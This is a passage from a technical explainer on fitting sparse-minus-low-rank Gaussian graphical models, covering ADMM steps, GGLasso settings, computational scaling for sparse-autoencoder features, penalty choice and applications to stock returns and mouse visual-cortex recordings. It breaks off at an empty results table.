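1. **Update $R$.** Find the eigenvectors $U$ and eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ of $\eta\hat\Sigma-(S-L+\eta\Lambda)$. Keep the eigenvectors and replace each eigenvalue by
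$$r_i=\tfrac12\Bigl(-\sigma_i+\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+4\eta}\Bigr).$$
2. **Measure the disagreement.** Compute $E=R-S+L-\eta\Lambda$.
3. **Update $S$.** Move every entry of $S+cE$ towards zero by $\eta c\lambda\gamma$, and set it to zero if it would cross zero. This is called soft-thresholding.
4. **Update $L$.** Find the eigenvalues of $L-cE$, subtract $\eta c\lambda$ from each, and replace any negative result with zero.
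5. **Update the record.** Subtract $(R-S+L)/\eta$ from $\Lambda$.

The formula in step 1 always gives positive eigenvalues, so $R$ is positive definite. Step 4 keeps $L$ positive semidefinite and lowers its rank. For example, with a threshold of 0.3, eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1 become 0.6, 0 and 0.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same $E$, so they update $S$ and $L$ together as one block. This allowed Ma, Xue and Zou to prove convergence to a global solution. A more obvious algorithm would update $R$, then $S$, then $L$, each time using the latest values of the others, but when they wrote, proofs that such three-part schemes converge required strong conditions.

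Peng and Shen use a similar algorithm for their wider model. Their eigenvalue step shrinks positive and negative eigenvalues towards zero by the same amount, so the result can have eigenvalues of both signs.

### When to stop

Ma, Xue and Zou stop when the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of $R-S+L$ falls below $10^{-5}$ times the largest of 1 and the norms of $R$, $S$ and $L$. They start with $\eta=p$ and divide it by four every ten iterations. On simulated problems with 1,000 variables, the algorithm took between 32 and 50 iterations.

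Their rule tests whether the three matrices agree, but not whether the objective has reached its minimum. Stopping too early can badly distort the graph. On one gene-expression data set with 1,000 variables, Ma, Xue and Zou compared their ADMM algorithm with LogdetPPA, the solver that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used. The two objective values differed by only 0.25%. LogdetPPA never produces exact zeros, so Ma, Xue and Zou counted its entries below $10^{-4}$ as zero. Even then, 1.45% of the entries in its $S$ were nonzero, compared with 0.14% for ADMM. Excluding the diagonal, that is about 6,750 edges compared with 200. Anyone interpreting individual edges should tighten the tolerance and check that the edge list stays the same.

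### Software

The Python package GGLasso can fit the full model. In *GGLasso*, Schaipp, Vlasovets and Müller (2021) compare the package with scikit-learn, which has no option for hidden variables, and regain, which has one. GGLasso still appears to be maintained, since ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* listing dates its latest code change to 28 July 2026.

According to GGLasso's *Detailled solver documentation*, the function `ADMM_SGL` includes the low-rank part when the user sets `latent=True`. Its argument `lambda1` corresponds to $\lambda\gamma$ and `mu1` to $\lambda$. By default it stops after 1,000 iterations, or earlier if measures of the mismatch between the matrices and of the solution's distance from optimal both fall below their tolerances.

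GGLasso does not penalise the diagonal of $S$, so the problem has no solution if a feature never fires, because that feature's diagonal entry can grow without limit and keep improving the fit. The unpenalised diagonal also slightly shifts the choice between edges and hidden variables. For a group of $m$ features connected by equal negative entries in $S$, a hidden variable has a smaller penalty than the edges when $\gamma>1/(m-1)$, whereas the threshold would be $1/(m-2)$ if the diagonal were penalised. A hidden variable can therefore replace even a single edge between two features when $\gamma>1$.

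The package also accepts a separate penalty weight for each pair of features. This is useful when the data include variables known to influence many features, such as position in the text or the main components of the SAE's reconstruction error. Setting the weight to zero for every pair that includes one of these variables lets it connect to any feature without penalty.

### Time and memory

Steps 1 and 4 each require all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a $p\times p$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $p^3$. Storing each $p\times p$ matrix in double precision takes $8p^2$ bytes.

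The "one million variables" in Ma, Xue and Zou's abstract are the entries of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Their largest tests had 2,000 recorded variables. They measured the first two times in the table on simulated data, using a 2.5 GHz laptop. The other times are extrapolated, assuming that time grows with $p^3$.

| Features | One matrix | Time on the 2012 laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 MB | about 1 minute |
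| 2,000 | 32 MB | 7–9 minutes |
| 6,400 | 330 MB | 4–5 hours |
| 32,768 | 8.6 GB | 3–4 weeks |
| 131,072 | 137 GB | 4–5 years |

Many of these test problems had almost empty graphs. In some of the 2,000-variable fits, only 0.05% of the entries in $S$ were nonzero, which is the share on the diagonal. The time per iteration doesn't depend on the number of edges, but a denser graph may take more iterations.

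Fitting tens of thousands of features is now feasible on current hardware. Suppose an iteration takes $20p^3$ operations, a fit takes 50 iterations, and a GPU sustains 10 trillion double-precision operations per second. The GPU would fit 32,768 features in about an hour and 131,072 in about two and a half days. Memory is the tighter limit, because the solver must store at least six $p \times p$ matrices. These take about 52 GB for 32,768 features, which fits on one large GPU, and 825 GB for 131,072. Choosing the penalties and checking stability can also take a hundred fits or more.

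For SAE features, the filter on firing rates from the previous section shrinks the problem. If 64 features are active per token on average, their firing rates add up to 64, so at most 6,400 features can fire on 1% of tokens or more, regardless of dictionary size. The full convex program is therefore practical for all the SAE features that fire often enough to give reliable estimates. The covariance matrix also takes little compute, since a token with 64 active features contributes only 4,096 nonzero products.

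More features also require more data. Yu and Honorio use the same convex program as the first step in estimating a directed graph. Their guarantee requires on the order of $\max(s\log p,\,rp)$ independent samples, where $s$ is the number of edges, $p$ the number of features and $r$ the number of hidden variables. With 32,768 features, three edges per feature and ten hidden variables, this is about 500,000 samples before constant factors.

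In Peng and Shen's 2026 simulations, with the sample fixed at 400 and 10% of it outliers, the relative error of their estimated precision matrix rose from 0.19 with 50 features to 0.40 with 400. For robust methods without a low-rank part, it rose from 0.39 to 0.47, so the low-rank part still helped with 400 features, but by much less. Each iteration of their algorithm also takes time proportional to $p^3$, so their work extends the model but doesn't reduce the computation needed for large problems.

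### Fitting a subset of the features

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to fit fewer features. The omitted features become hidden variables, and some may affect too few of the remaining features for $L$ to absorb their effects. For example, if three features form a chain with diagonal entries of 1 and edges of −0.3, dropping the middle one gives the two ends a partial correlation of about 0.10, which looks like an edge.

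A random subset is a particularly bad choice because it keeps few of the true edges. If each of 32,768 features has three edges, there are 49,152 edges, but a random 1,000 features will contain both ends of only about 46 of them. It is better to start from a feature of interest and add the features most correlated with it. A researcher can also include the first few principal components of the omitted features as extra variables, leaving their edges unpenalised, to represent what the omitted features have in common.

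To cover a whole dictionary, one could divide the 32,768 features into 64 groups of 512 and fit each pair of groups together. This takes 2,016 fits of 1,024 features, or one to two days on the 2012 laptop, and the fits can run in parallel. Two features in the same group appear together in 63 fits, each time with a different second group. If the edge between them disappears in some of these fits, then in the others it probably reflected an indirect path through features those fits left out. Two features from different groups appear together in only one fit, so their edge can't be checked this way.

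The graphical lasso problem can be split into smaller ones without changing the answer. GGLasso's *Algorithms* page explains that solving each block separately is enough if the precision matrix consists of unconnected blocks. To find the blocks, the package sets small entries of the sample covariance matrix to zero and looks for groups of features with no remaining connections between the groups. It offers this shortcut only for fits without hidden variables, because a low-rank part can connect every feature and the eigenvalue condition above involves all of them at once. A hidden variable that affects many features also tends to leave correlations too large to set to zero, so there may be only one block.

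### Writing the low-rank part as a product

Avoiding the eigendecompositions also saves time. In *Speeding Up Latent Variable Gaussian Graphical Model Estimation via Nonconvex Optimizations*, Xu, Ma and Gu (2017) write the low-rank part as $ZZ^{\top}$, where $Z$ has $p$ rows and $r$ columns. This limits the rank to $r$ without a penalty. Their algorithm alternates between gradient steps for $S$ and $Z$, keeping only the $s$ largest entries of $S$ after each of its steps.

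The table gives their average times on simulated data, measured on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The ADMM column is for the convex program.

| Features | Hidden variables | Samples | ADMM | Factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.1 s | 0.03 s |
| 500 | 5 | 10,000 | 26 s | 0.5 s |
| 1,000 | 8 | 25,000 | 157 s | 7 s |
| 5,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 5.9 hours | 7.4 minutes |

Xu and colleagues say each iteration takes time of order $p^2r$. However, computing the gradient also requires inverting the full precision matrix, which generally takes time proportional to $p^3$. Inverting a matrix is much faster than finding all its eigenvectors, so the speed-up is real, but it may not keep growing with $p$ as their formula suggests. The running time rose about 60-fold from 1,000 to 5,000 features. If the number of iterations stayed the same, the increase would be about 31-fold under their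 formula and 125-fold under cubic growth.

The sign is also a problem, because hidden variables subtract a positive semidefinite matrix from $S$, but the published algorithm adds $ZZ^{\top}$. A positive semidefinite matrix is at least as far from a negative semidefinite one as zero is, so the error in the low-rank part must be at least as large as the true hidden effects. Xu and colleagues report errors of about 0.02 or less for this part in these simulations. If their code matches the paper, the true hidden effects were at most that large, and the simulations hardly test whether the method can recover them. If the code uses the opposite sign, the paper describes it incorrectly. Either way, modeling hidden variables requires fitting $S-ZZ^{\top}$ and checking at each step that it remains positive definite.

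The factorised problem is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. Xu and colleagues prove convergence only from a starting point close enough to the true parameters. They look for one by inverting the sample covariance matrix, keeping the $s$ largest entries of the inverse as $S$, and building $Z$ from the leading components of the remainder. This initialisation, which resembles Ren and Zhou's procedure, fails when there are fewer samples than features. A researcher must also choose $r$ and $s$ in advance.

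The method still seems useful for large problems, especially for refitting many resampled data sets when each fit starts from a good convex solution. *Fast Algorithms for Learning Latent Variables in Graphical Models* (Soltani and Hegde, 2017) proposes other fast nonconvex algorithms but focuses on estimating $L$, which matters less for mapping features.

### Removing the leading components first

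A third option is to subtract the $r$ largest principal components and then fit a sparse graph, as in the simpler of two procedures from Wang, Franks and Oh. Finding the components takes time of order $p^2r$, and any fast graphical-lasso solver can then fit the graph, including the one that splits the problem into blocks.

This approach assumes that the largest components contain only hidden influences. We have good reason to expect a few broad influences in some kinds of data. *Efficient Latent Variable Graphical Model Selection via Split Bregman Method* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2011) fitted the full sparse-minus-low-rank model to thousands of genes and found that a few dozen hidden factors could explain most of the correlation. But a large family of related features can also produce a leading component, and subtracting it would remove the dependencies the researcher wants to find.

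The subtraction also leaves $r$ directions with no variance, much as LayerNorm does. With many features this hardly matters, because subtracting a broad component leaves only tiny correlations, which any reasonable penalty will set to zero. But in the four-feature example, the subtraction reversed the sign of the true edge.

Spectral deconfounding shrinks the leading components instead of removing them. One common version, the trim transform, caps the singular values of the data matrix at their median and then runs a sparse regression on the result. The cap considerably weakens a broad hidden influence, which lies mostly in the leading components, but it has less effect on a dependence between two features, which usually spreads across many components.

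The trim transform needs one decomposition of the data, while ADMM needs two in every iteration, and the researcher doesn't have to choose the number of hidden variables. But it shrinks about half of the components even when there are no hidden variables, which wastes some information. It also doesn't estimate $L$, so the researcher can't directly see what it removed.

### Leaving out the low-rank part

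The nodewise lasso is the easiest method to scale, and researchers have already used it to build dependency graphs of SAE features. Each feature has its own regression, so the work divides easily among machines, and storing only the nonzero coefficients avoids a dense $p\times p$ result. The drawback is that the model doesn't represent hidden variables.

The legal-text example has 1,000 features and no true edges. With variances scaled to 1, the exact covariance matrix and a penalty of 0.1, the nodewise lasso still gives every feature a coefficient of 0.0008 on each of the other 999, so the graph has all 499,500 possible edges. A cutoff on coefficient size would remove them, along with any true edges that are equally weak. In a finite sample, noise makes some of these coefficients larger and others zero, so the graph can look sparse even though every edge in it is false.

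A compromise that takes little computation is to add the first few principal components of all the features to every regression, without penalising their coefficients. Each regression then adjusts for the broadest influences and can still be solved separately. Like subtracting components, this requires choosing how many to include, and it can remove real dependencies within large families of features. Comparing its edges with those from the full convex program on a few thousand features would show how much worse the approximation is before it is applied to a whole dictionary.

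## Choosing the penalties and reading the two parts

A solver returns one split for each choice of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, and different choices can give very different graphs from the same data. The best setting for predicting new activations is usually not the best one for finding edges.

### What each penalty controls

In the convex program, $\lambda\gamma$ sets the penalty on edges in $S$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on hidden directions in $L$. Lowering $\lambda$ weakens both penalties, so the fit usually gains edges and rank. Raising $\gamma$ while $\lambda$ stays fixed strengthens only the penalty on edges, which moves dependence from $S$ into $L$.

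In GGLasso, which leaves the diagonal of $S$ unpenalised, $\gamma$ has a limited useful range. When $L=0$, every off-diagonal entry of $\hat\Sigma-W$ is at most $\lambda\gamma$ in size, so no eigenvalue of that matrix can exceed $(p-1)\lambda\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(p-1)$, this bound is below $\lambda$, and the fit is a plain graphical lasso whatever the data. If $\gamma$ is above 1, a hidden variable adds less to the penalty than a single edge, so $S$ has no edges and the fit is a factor analysis. With 1,000 features, the useful range is therefore about 0.001 to 1.

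The original program also penalises the diagonal, so it has no such upper limit. In another comment titled *Discussion*, Yuan (2012) used the original code with its default of $\gamma=5$. With the same value, GGLasso would return an empty graph.

The size of the sampling noise gives a starting point for the penalties. For independent features with variance 1, the largest eigenvalue of the noise in $\hat\Sigma$ is about $2\sqrt{p/n}+p/n$, and its largest off-diagonal entry is about $\sqrt{4(\log p)/n}$. With 1,000 features and 256,000 independent samples, these are 0.13 and 0.010. Setting $\lambda$ to the first and $\lambda\gamma$ to the second gives $\gamma\approx0.08$. This ratio is roughly $\sqrt{(\log p)/p}$ and hardly depends on $n$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues likewise say in their rejoinder that $\lambda$ should change with the sample size but $\gamma$ ideally should not. Real features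 are correlated, so these values are only first guesses.

### Settings for prediction and settings for the graph

Held-out likelihood is the natural criterion for choosing the penalties when the goal is prediction. One fits the model on some documents and computes $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma_{\text{test}}K)-\log\det K$ on the others; lower is better. Each document should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because tokens from the same document are dependent.

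This score has two weaknesses for finding edges. It depends only on $K=S-L$, so it can't distinguish two splits of the same $K$, such as the one with ten connected features and the one with a single hidden cause. False edges also barely change it. With 256,000 samples, 1,000 needless edges raise the expected loss by only about 0.002 nats per token (a nat is the natural-log unit of likelihood). A penalty of 0.01 shrinks every true edge by about 0.01, which raises the loss by about 0.075 nats when there are 1,500 true edges. Cross-validation therefore favours a small penalty, which lets false edges in.

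Melikechi, Dunson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Local Graph Estimation with Pathwise False Discovery Control* that predictive accuracy alone is not a principled basis for learning structure. But choosing a sparse graph doesn't necessarily prevent false edges. In one example, they looked for the edges around one target variable, using 200 samples of 100 Gaussian variables with no hidden variables. They tuned the graphical lasso to the sparsest graph in which the target had any neighbour, and it still returned 12 true edges and 699 false ones. Their own method, which repeatedly subsamples the data, returned 21 true edges and 3 false ones.

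Information criteria add a fixed penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds $\log n$ for each edge to minus twice the log-likelihood, and the extended version (EBIC) typically adds a further $2\log p$ to account for the many possible edges. In the 1,000-feature example, an edge needs a partial correlation of about 0.007 to pass BIC and 0.010 to pass EBIC. Among half a million unconnected pairs, about 200 would pass BIC by chance and probably none would pass EBIC. These counts assume independent samples. If the 256,000 tokens carry only as much information as 128,000 independent ones, about 150 unconnected pairs would pass EBIC too, so $n$ should be the effective sample size.

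EBIC does not clearly specify how much to penalize a hidden variable, because its extra term corrects for the number of possible edges. If the penalty is based on parameter counts, one hidden variable adds about as much penalty as 1,000 edges when there are 1,000 features.

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, refits the model on many random halves of the data and keeps the edges that appear in most of them. If each fit returns $q$ edges on average out of $N$ possible pairs, and an edge must appear in a share $\pi$ of the fits, the expected number of false edges is at most

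$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)N}.$$

With $q=3{,}000$, $\pi=0.9$ and 1,000 features, the bound is about 23 false edges. It assumes that all false edges are equally likely to appear, which is doubtful when hidden variables affect some pairs more than others. Stability also doesn't protect against systematic mistakes. For example, the false edge between "plaintiff" and statute citations would appear in nearly every half-sample of the data.

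The original advice, from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, is to solve the program for several values of $\gamma$ and choose one from a range where the signs in $S$ and the rank of $L$ stay the same. They set $\lambda$ in proportion to $\sqrt{p/n}$ and suggest cross-validation as an option for real data. Yuan's simulation, with 198 recorded variables and two hidden ones connected to all of them, supports the advice about $\gamma$. The results barely changed over a wide range of $\gamma$ but depended heavily on $\lambda$. In GGLasso, however, every value of $\gamma$ above 1 gives the same empty graph, so a stable range is informative only if it lies well inside the limits.

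One can also drop $\gamma$ and fix the rank of $L$, which Lauritzen and Meinshausen suggest may be easier than choosing a trace penalty. In Yuan's simulation, fixing the rank recovered the graph slightly better than the convex program, and any rank from 2 to 10 gave similar results. However, the problem becomes nonconvex and may have several local solutions.

A sensible way to map features is to set $\lambda$ near the noise level, sweep $\gamma$, and keep the edges that remain in both the sweep and the resampling. Held-out likelihood is still useful for checking that the model fits better than a plain graphical lasso.

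### The stock-return example

The model of monthly returns for 84 companies over 216 months shows what a good fit does and doesn't establish.

| | With hidden variables | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | 5 | 0 |
| Edges | 135 | 646 |
| Parameters | 84 + 135 + 5 × 84 = 639 | 84 + 646 = 730 |
| KL divergence from the sample distribution | 17.7 | 44.4 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The model with hidden variables is closer to the data and has fewer parameters. (Its count is even ten too high, because rotating the five hidden variables leaves $L$ unchanged.)

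But Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured both divergences against the same sample covariance matrix they used for fitting, so a low value can reflect fitted noise. With 84 Gaussian variables and 216 independent samples, even the true distribution would have an expected divergence of about 10 or 18, depending on the direction of the divergence. The graphical lasso's 44.4 is well above either figure, so that model misses real structure or shrinks it too much. The model with a divergence of 17.7 is near the level expected of the true distribution, but that doesn't show it would predict new months well. The comparison also depends on the penalties, since a weaker one would have brought the graphical lasso closer to the sample but added edges.

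The edges look reasonable. Besides the three pairs named earlier, the strongest include Halliburton and Baker Hughes, Intel and Texas Instruments, Apple and Dell, and Microsoft and Dell. Several of the strongest edges join companies in different classes of the official industry classification, so the graph doesn't simply reproduce that classification. Resampling helps show which edges to trust. Of the 28 edges that held up in Lauritzen and Meinshausen's bootstrap fits, 25 were also in the original graph, a much higher share than for their full list.

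### Reading the sparse part

The entries of $S$ depend on the features' scales, so it is better to convert them to partial correlations, using the earlier formula with $S$ in place of $K$. The difference between these and the partial correlations from $K$ shows how much the estimated hidden variables affect each pair.

The penalties shrink these values, so one should refit the model without the penalties before comparing strengths, keeping the chosen edges and rank fixed. The refit should use documents that were not used to choose the edges. Otherwise the edges will look too strong, because some were chosen partly by chance.

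Some uses don't require separating the two parts accurately. Ma and colleagues combine entries from both parts into a list of candidate links, which a causal discovery algorithm then searches, so a link assigned to the wrong part does little harm. In a map of features, the same error creates a false or missing edge.

### Reading the low-rank part

*California Reservoir Drought Sensitivity and Exhaustion Risk Using Statistical Graphical Models* (2016) applies the method to reservoir volumes and equates the rank of the low-rank part with the number of hidden variables. For a neural network, it is safer to describe the rank as the number of hidden directions, because a single topic label can add several.

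These directions are the eigenvectors $u_k$ in $L=\sum_k\nu_ku_ku_k^{\top}$, where $\nu_k$ are the nonzero eigenvalues. The largest entries of $u_k$ show which features that direction affects most. Each input also gets a score $\sqrt{\nu_k}\,u_k^{\top}x$, which estimates its position along that direction.

When there is more than one eigenvector, the axes are arbitrary, so naming each eigenvector after its top features is unreliable. It is better to regress each measured candidate, such as topic, token position or activation norm, on all the scores together, because the share of variance explained, $R^2$, is the same for any choice of axes. Almost any few combinations of features will predict topic to some extent, so $R^2$ needs a baseline, and the same number of leading principal components would be a demanding one. Even a correct candidate won't reach an $R^2$ of 1, because the scores are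 imperfect estimates. In the four-feature example the limit is about 0.78.

Taeb and Chandrasekaran (2016), in *Interpreting Latent Variables in Factor Models via Convex Optimization*, go further and test whether candidates can replace hidden variables. They fit the recorded variables $y$ and the candidates $z$ together, with a penalty that favours a low-rank link between them. If $\Theta$ is the joint precision matrix, the original hidden effect should split into

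$$L_{\text{old}}\approx L_{\text{new}}+\Theta_{yz}\Theta_{zz}^{-1}\Theta_{zy}.$$

The candidates explain the second term. If that term has rank $d$, the rank of $L$ should fall by $d$, and the sum of the two terms should stay close to the original $L$.

They tried this on the monthly stock prices of 45 companies from 1982 to 2016, starting from a factor model with ten hidden variables. Thirteen economic candidates explained two dimensions, and eight hidden variables remained. The euro–dollar exchange rate and government spending were the most relevant candidates, while mortgage rates and oil imports were less useful. In a language model, the obvious candidates may also explain only a small part of $L$. Their model has no edges among the recorded variables, so using it here means replacing its diagonal matrix with a sparse $S$, a change their theory doesn't cover.

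Before interpreting an estimated direction, one should check that it is real. Estimated directions are almost never exactly right, so they can't be sorted into correct and incorrect. Taeb, Shah and Chandrasekaran (2018), in *False Discovery and Its Control in Low-Rank Estimation*, instead count each one as partly true and partly false. A direction at an angle $\theta$ to the true hidden space counts as $\cos^2\theta$ of a true discovery and $\sin^2\theta$ of a false one. At 30 degrees, that is 0.75 true and 0.25 false.

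A version of stability selection for low-rank estimation splits the data in half 50 times and estimates the low-rank part on all 100 halves. For $L$, one would average the projection matrices onto the estimated column spaces, then keep the eigenvectors of the average whose eigenvalues exceed a cutoff such as 0.9. In experiments, this method gave a much lower rank than cross-validation, with similar or better predictions, and depended less on the penalty. The real data came from recommender systems and mineral images, so it is still unclear how well the method works for $S-L$.

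### Signs of a bad split

If a few broad influences explain what the omitted features share with the recorded ones, the rank of $L$ should level off as the researcher adds features. Some growth is normal because weak influences are easier to detect with more features. Growth in proportion to the number of features suggests that $L$ is capturing small groups of related features.

The eigenvectors can confirm this. For an eigenvector $u$ of length 1, $1/\sum_iu_i^4$ is roughly the number of features it involves. This value is $p$ when $u$ is spread evenly over all $p$ features and 2 when it affects two features equally. A direction that involves only a few features could also be a set of edges. When several hidden directions have similar strength, the eigenvectors may mix narrow directions with broad ones, so a large value of $1/\sum_iu_i^4$ is less conclusive.

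Edges that appear and vanish as $\gamma$ changes are another warning, and which edges change together matters more than how many change. If all the edges in a group vanish together while the rank rises by one, the data probably can't distinguish a connected group from a shared hidden cause. At $\gamma=0.08$, for example, GGLasso replaces fully connected groups of 14 or more features with hidden variables when their entries in $S$ are equal and negative. Reporting such a group as a whole is more honest than listing its edges.

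$L$ can also absorb sampling noise. Suppose the 1,000 features are independent, the sample size is 256,000, and the edge penalty is high enough to keep $S$ empty. Halving $\lambda$ from its noise level of 0.13 would then produce roughly 200 spurious hidden directions. Noise directions have small eigenvalues, differ between halves of the data, and tend to disappear as the sample grows at a fixed penalty. The risk is greater for the stock data, which have 84 variables and 216 samples. The noise level for independent variables with variance 1 is then about 1.6, so some of the five hidden variables could be noise if $\lambda$ was lower than that on the same scale.

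### A test with hidden variables and no edges

The main question is how many edges the method would report if hidden variables caused all the dependence. None of these checks measures this directly, but simulation can.

1. Fit a model with hidden variables and a diagonal $S$, using the rank from the full fit and no penalty on $L$. Deleting the edges from the fitted $S$ is not enough, because what remains may not be positive definite, and the penalised $L$ understates the hidden influence.
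2. Simulate data from this model with the same number of documents and tokens. Transform each simulated feature to match the real one's firing rate and distribution of strengths, and make tokens within a document as dependent as the real ones.
3. Run the whole analysis on the simulated data, including the choice of penalties, and count the edges.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the counts with the number of edges in the real data.

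If the real data give 3,000 edges and the simulations average 300, hidden variables and the method's errors could account for about a tenth of them. If the simulations average 2,500, the graph is of little use. The transformation in step 2 matters because thresholding can itself create false edges.

Testing with independent features would be weaker, because independence removes the effects of hidden variables along with the edges. Shuffling each feature separately does the same. The nodewise lasso could pass such a test and still connect every pair in the legal-text example. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* sets its penalty to favour an empty graph when the variables are independent. In most of its simulations, this worked about as well as EBIC with far fewer fits.

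The test is useful only when the rank in step 1 is low and each simulated hidden variable affects many features, because enough narrow hidden variables can reproduce any graph. In the four-feature example, a second hidden variable that affects only features 1 and 2 can replace the true edge. Data simulated from that model would show the edge as often as the real data do. With a few broad hidden variables, the test can show that broad influences don't explain the edges, but it can't rule out a separate hidden cause for each pair.

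A method that never reports an edge would also pass, so one can add known edges of realistic strength to the simulated model and count how many the analysis recovers.

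## What the method found in recordings of brain cells

Any recording of a brain misses most of the cells that influence the recorded ones, so neuroscientists face a problem much like the one in artificial networks. In 2015, Yatsenko and colleagues fitted the sparse-minus-low-rank model to groups of 150 to 350 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The model predicted held-out data slightly better than four simpler estimators. Its edges looked biologically sensible, but the researchers had no map of the actual synapses to compare them with.

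### Recording nearly every cell in a small volume

Yatsenko and colleagues used calcium imaging, in which a dye inside each cell changes brightness when the cell fires. Their microscope recorded nearly every neuron in a block of tissue 200 micrometres wide and 100 deep at least 100 times a second. They estimated firing rates from the brightness and grouped them into 150-millisecond bins.

The sedated mice saw striped patterns moving in two or five directions, and each direction appeared 100 to 300 times. The researchers subtracted each cell's average response to each direction, leaving only the variation between repeats of the same stimulus. This removes the stimulus as a known common cause before the fit, much as regressing out token position would in a language model. The remaining correlations were tiny, averaging 0.018 across sites.

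The data were scarce by the standards of language models. The recordings averaged 22 minutes, which gives at most about 8,800 bins per site, or 30 bins per cell at a site with 292 cells.

### A small but consistent gain in prediction

The comparison covered 27 sites in 14 mice and used nested cross-validation. Yatsenko and colleagues set aside a tenth of the trials for testing, chose each estimator's settings by a second cross-validation within the other nine tenths, and repeated this until every trial had served as test data. They kept all the bins from one trial together, for the same reason that tokens from one document should be kept together.

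The table gives the median amount by which each rival's loss exceeded that of the sparse-minus-low-rank estimator. The loss is twice the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of cells, and its units are labeled "nats per cell per bin". The last column converts this excess to the total log-likelihood lost per bin in a population of 292 cells.

| Rival estimator | What it does | Median extra loss | Nats per bin for 292 cells |
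|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | Uses the raw estimate | 0.039 | 5.7 |
| Sparse only | Allows edges but no hidden variables | 0.0059 | 0.86 |
| Factor model | Allows hidden variables but no edges | 0.0029 | 0.42 |
| Diagonal shrinkage | Moves all covariances towards zero by the same proportion | 0.0016 | 0.23 |

All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The sparse-only estimator was the worst of the three structured models, so including hidden variables clearly helped. But the next-best estimator was diagonal shrinkage, which has neither a graph nor hidden variables.

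Better control of noise could by itself produce a gain of 0.23 nats. With 8,800 independent bins, each needless parameter worsens the result by about 0.00006 nats per bin, so avoiding about 4,000 of them would produce the same gain. The full covariance matrix of 292 cells has 42,778 free parameters. Yatsenko and colleagues give a similar warning, citing Stein's paradox, in which pulling an estimate towards an arbitrary simple target can improve it even when the target is wrong.

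The factor model in this comparison also differs from the sparse plus low-rank model in two ways. It has no edges, and it limits the number of hidden variables without shrinking their effects, whereas the trace penalty in the convex program does both. Some of the sparse plus low-rank model's advantage may therefore come from the shrinkage rather than the edges. Fitting the convex program with a diagonal $S$ would separate the two effects.

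The 50-variable simulations described earlier give some reason to trust the ranking, because cross-validation put the estimators in the same order as their true errors. When the simulated data had edges but no hidden variables, the sparse-minus-low-rank estimator correctly found no hidden variables and did almost as well as the sparse-only one. However, the simulations measured the accuracy of the estimated covariance matrix, which can be high even when many edges are wrong. Also, the simulated model with both edges and hidden variables had only three hidden variables, a far smaller proportion than the estimator found in real tissue.

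### A graph with 72 hidden directions

At the site with 292 cells, 92.8% of the off-diagonal entries of $S$ were zero. That leaves about 3,060 edges, with each cell linked to about 21 others on average. The low-rank part had rank 72.

Yatsenko and colleagues compared the edges in $S$ with an equal number of pairs that had the strongest correlations. Of those pairs, 27.7% also had an edge in $S$, whereas chance would give about 7%. A map based on thresholded correlations would still have missed most of the edges.

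A rank of 72 is about a quarter of the number of cells, which is hard to reconcile with a few hidden variables. $L$ takes roughly 18,500 parameters to describe and $S$ another 3,350, together about half of what an unrestricted covariance matrix needs. The estimated split is also far outside the range where theory guarantees recovery, because $\mu\xi$ is at least 18 and the limit is 1/2.

The high rank could have several causes. Cross-validation tends to choose weak penalties, so some of the 72 directions may be noise. The cells also receive input from many neurons outside the imaged block, each of which may reach only some of the recorded cells. The researchers had also subtracted the first principal component from the raw brightness signals to remove movement caused by the heartbeat. This may have removed the broadest shared influence before the method was applied.

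The number of hidden directions also grew with the number of recorded cells, which can mean that $L$ is capturing small groups of related variables (see the previous section). The evidence is indirect because the populations came from different sites rather than being different-sized samples of one population. Fitting nested subsets of the cells at one site would be a better test.

The number of edges varied greatly between sites. At several large sites, the estimator attributed most of the correlation to hidden variables and found few edges. Yatsenko and colleagues suggest that differences in brain state and recording quality may explain this. If so, part of the graph reflects recording conditions rather than how the cells are connected.

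### Negative edges, distance and tuning

At the example site, 28.7% of the edges had negative partial correlations, although most of the raw correlations were positive. Most of these negative edges joined cells whose raw correlation was low even though the rest of the matrix implied it should be high. Yatsenko and colleagues think the negative edges may reflect inhibition, in which one cell's activity suppresses another's.

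A less interesting possibility is that subtracting the principal component produced some of the negative edges. Removing a signal shared by the whole population can create negative partial correlations, as in Peng and Shen's brain-imaging example, and the original method cannot put them in $L$. The effect of removing one component from 292 cells may be small, but repeating the fit without the subtraction would show how many negative edges depend on it.

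The better evidence for the edges comes from the cells' preferred orientations and positions, which the estimator never used. A neuron's preferred orientation is the angle of the stripes to which it responds most strongly. At the five sites with the most edges, positive edges were more common between cells with similar preferred orientations. They were also 3.2 times as likely between cells less than 25 micrometres apart sideways as between cells more than 150 micrometres apart. Negative edges depended much less on distance and did not become less common as preferred orientations diverged.

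This pattern resembles known wiring, in which excitatory cells connect selectively within local groups and inhibitory cells connect to nearly all the excitatory cells nearby. The pattern would be very unlikely if the edges were pure noise. However, Yatsenko and colleagues point out that the sparsity penalty exaggerates it somewhat by removing weak dependencies more readily than strong ones. A bigger problem is that neighbouring cells with similar preferences probably share inputs as well as synapses. An unrecorded neuron that drives just two of the recorded cells produces the same kind of edge as a direct connection, and the two cases can't be distinguished by the cells' distance and tuning.

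### Later studies of recorded neurons

Wang and Allen (2021) argue in *Thresholded Graphical Lasso Adjusts for Latent Variables* that a much simpler method works better. They run the graphical lasso with a weak penalty and then delete every entry below a cutoff, on the theory that hidden variables mostly create weak false edges. They compared the methods on public recordings of 227 neurons in mouse visual cortex, made while the mice watched stripes moving in eight directions.

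The plain graphical lasso gave a very dense graph. The sparse-minus-low-rank method gave a sparser one, and thresholding gave the sparsest. With no true graph to compare against, Wang and Allen counted how many edges joined neurons with the same preferred direction:

| Method | Edges joining neurons with the same preference |
|---|---|
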